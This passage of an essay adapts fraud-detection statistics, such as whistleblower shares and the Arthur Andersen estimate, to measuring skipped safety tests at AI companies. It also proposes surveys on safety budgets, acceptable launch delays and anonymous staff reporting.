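Employees expose a substantial minority of known frauds. Dyck and colleagues credit them with exposing 17% of 216 cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the financial regulator. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, found that employees supplied 55% of tips. Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026) reports that 43% of those frauds came to light after a tip, so employees' tips exposed about 24% of them (55%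 of 43%). A typical fraud had lasted a year before it was discovered.

These studies start from detected frauds, so they measure the share that employees exposed. To judge a new accusation, a reader needs to know how often employees' accusations are true. The best-known whistleblower in a case may not be the person who exposed it. Dyck and colleagues credit the exposure of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the media called its whistleblower. They may also give employees too little credit, since some could have secretly tipped off a journalist.

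It is possible to estimate how many cases remain hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, started from a simple relationship:

share of companies committing fraud = share caught committing fraud ÷ chance that a fraud is caught

Only frauds that are caught can be observed directly. To estimate the chance of being caught, Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched them for fraud. The study counted only frauds that had begun before the scandal, and assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies. On that assumption, if the extra scrutiny exposed fraud among Andersen's clients at three times the rate found elsewhere, ordinary scrutiny catches at most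 a third of frauds.

Their best estimate is 33%, with a range of 24% to 45%. This implies that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. (The frauds are alleged, because companies nearly always settle such cases before a verdict.)

Anthropic's search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure was a little like the scrutiny of Andersen's clients. For a proper estimate, outside auditors could thoroughly examine a random sample of launches from every frontier AI company. Dividing the rate of skipped tests that companies find themselves by the rate the auditors find would show how much neglect normally stays hidden. This measurement would not depend on insiders' willingness to speak out, but it would still be a rate of lapses rather than an amount of money.

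### Questions that would produce an amount

Surveys could better estimate how much respondents think should go to AI safety by making them choose between priorities. The simplest way is to ask them to divide a fixed budget, such as $100 million of public research money, between AI safety, AI capabilities, cancer and pandemic preparedness. The average share for safety would be a specific figure that others could dispute. However, people tend to spread money evenly over the options listed, so the choice of options would influence the result.

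Economists who put a value on clean air or wilderness often use a different format, in which each person sees one randomly chosen price and accepts or refuses it. A survey of AI researchers could do the same with the share of capability research that society should move to safety. The answers might look like these invented ones:

| Share of capability research moved to safety | Respondents who agree |
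|---|---|
| 1% | 80% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 20% | 38% |

Support falls to half at about 13%, which would be the typical respondent's limit. In an ordinary survey, all of the 80% might have answered "more". But this format can overstate support, because people accept higher prices in a survey than when they have to pay. Telling only half of the respondents how much society now spends on safety would show how much that knowledge affects their answers.

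A survey could similarly ask whether respondents would accept a six-month delay in the next generation of models if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Suppose economists estimate that the delay would cost society $100 billion. Anyone who accepts it is treating the catastrophe as a loss of at least $10 trillion, since 1% of $10 trillion is $100 billion. Varying the length of the delay and the reduction in risk would narrow the figure down.

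Such answers would still be preferences, and people can prefer the wrong amount. Opinion can stand in for a measurement only where the person answering knows the subject. AI researchers could estimate how much an extra billion dollars would reduce a particular risk, which is roughly k in the worked model. Economists are better placed to estimate the cost of delay. Company staff know how much computing power a safety team received and how many more weeks of testing they wanted before the last launch. An estimate built from these parts would have wide margins of error, but readers could see which part caused them.

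Survey wording also needs testing, since "prioritize" may mean money to one person and delay to another. Grace's team tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, according to AI Impacts. The same method would work for questions about budgets and delays.

The most useful new evidence from inside the companies would be an anonymous survey of all staff, run by an outside body with a full list of employees. Suppose 80% respond and 60% of them say that deadlines have cut safety tests short. Then between 48% and 68% of all staff would say so, however the rest would have answered. That range is far narrower than a 15% response rate allows. The survey should include questions about management's commitment to safety, which have proved useful in other industries. Repeating it every few months would show whether the companies with the worst ratings went on to have the most incidents.
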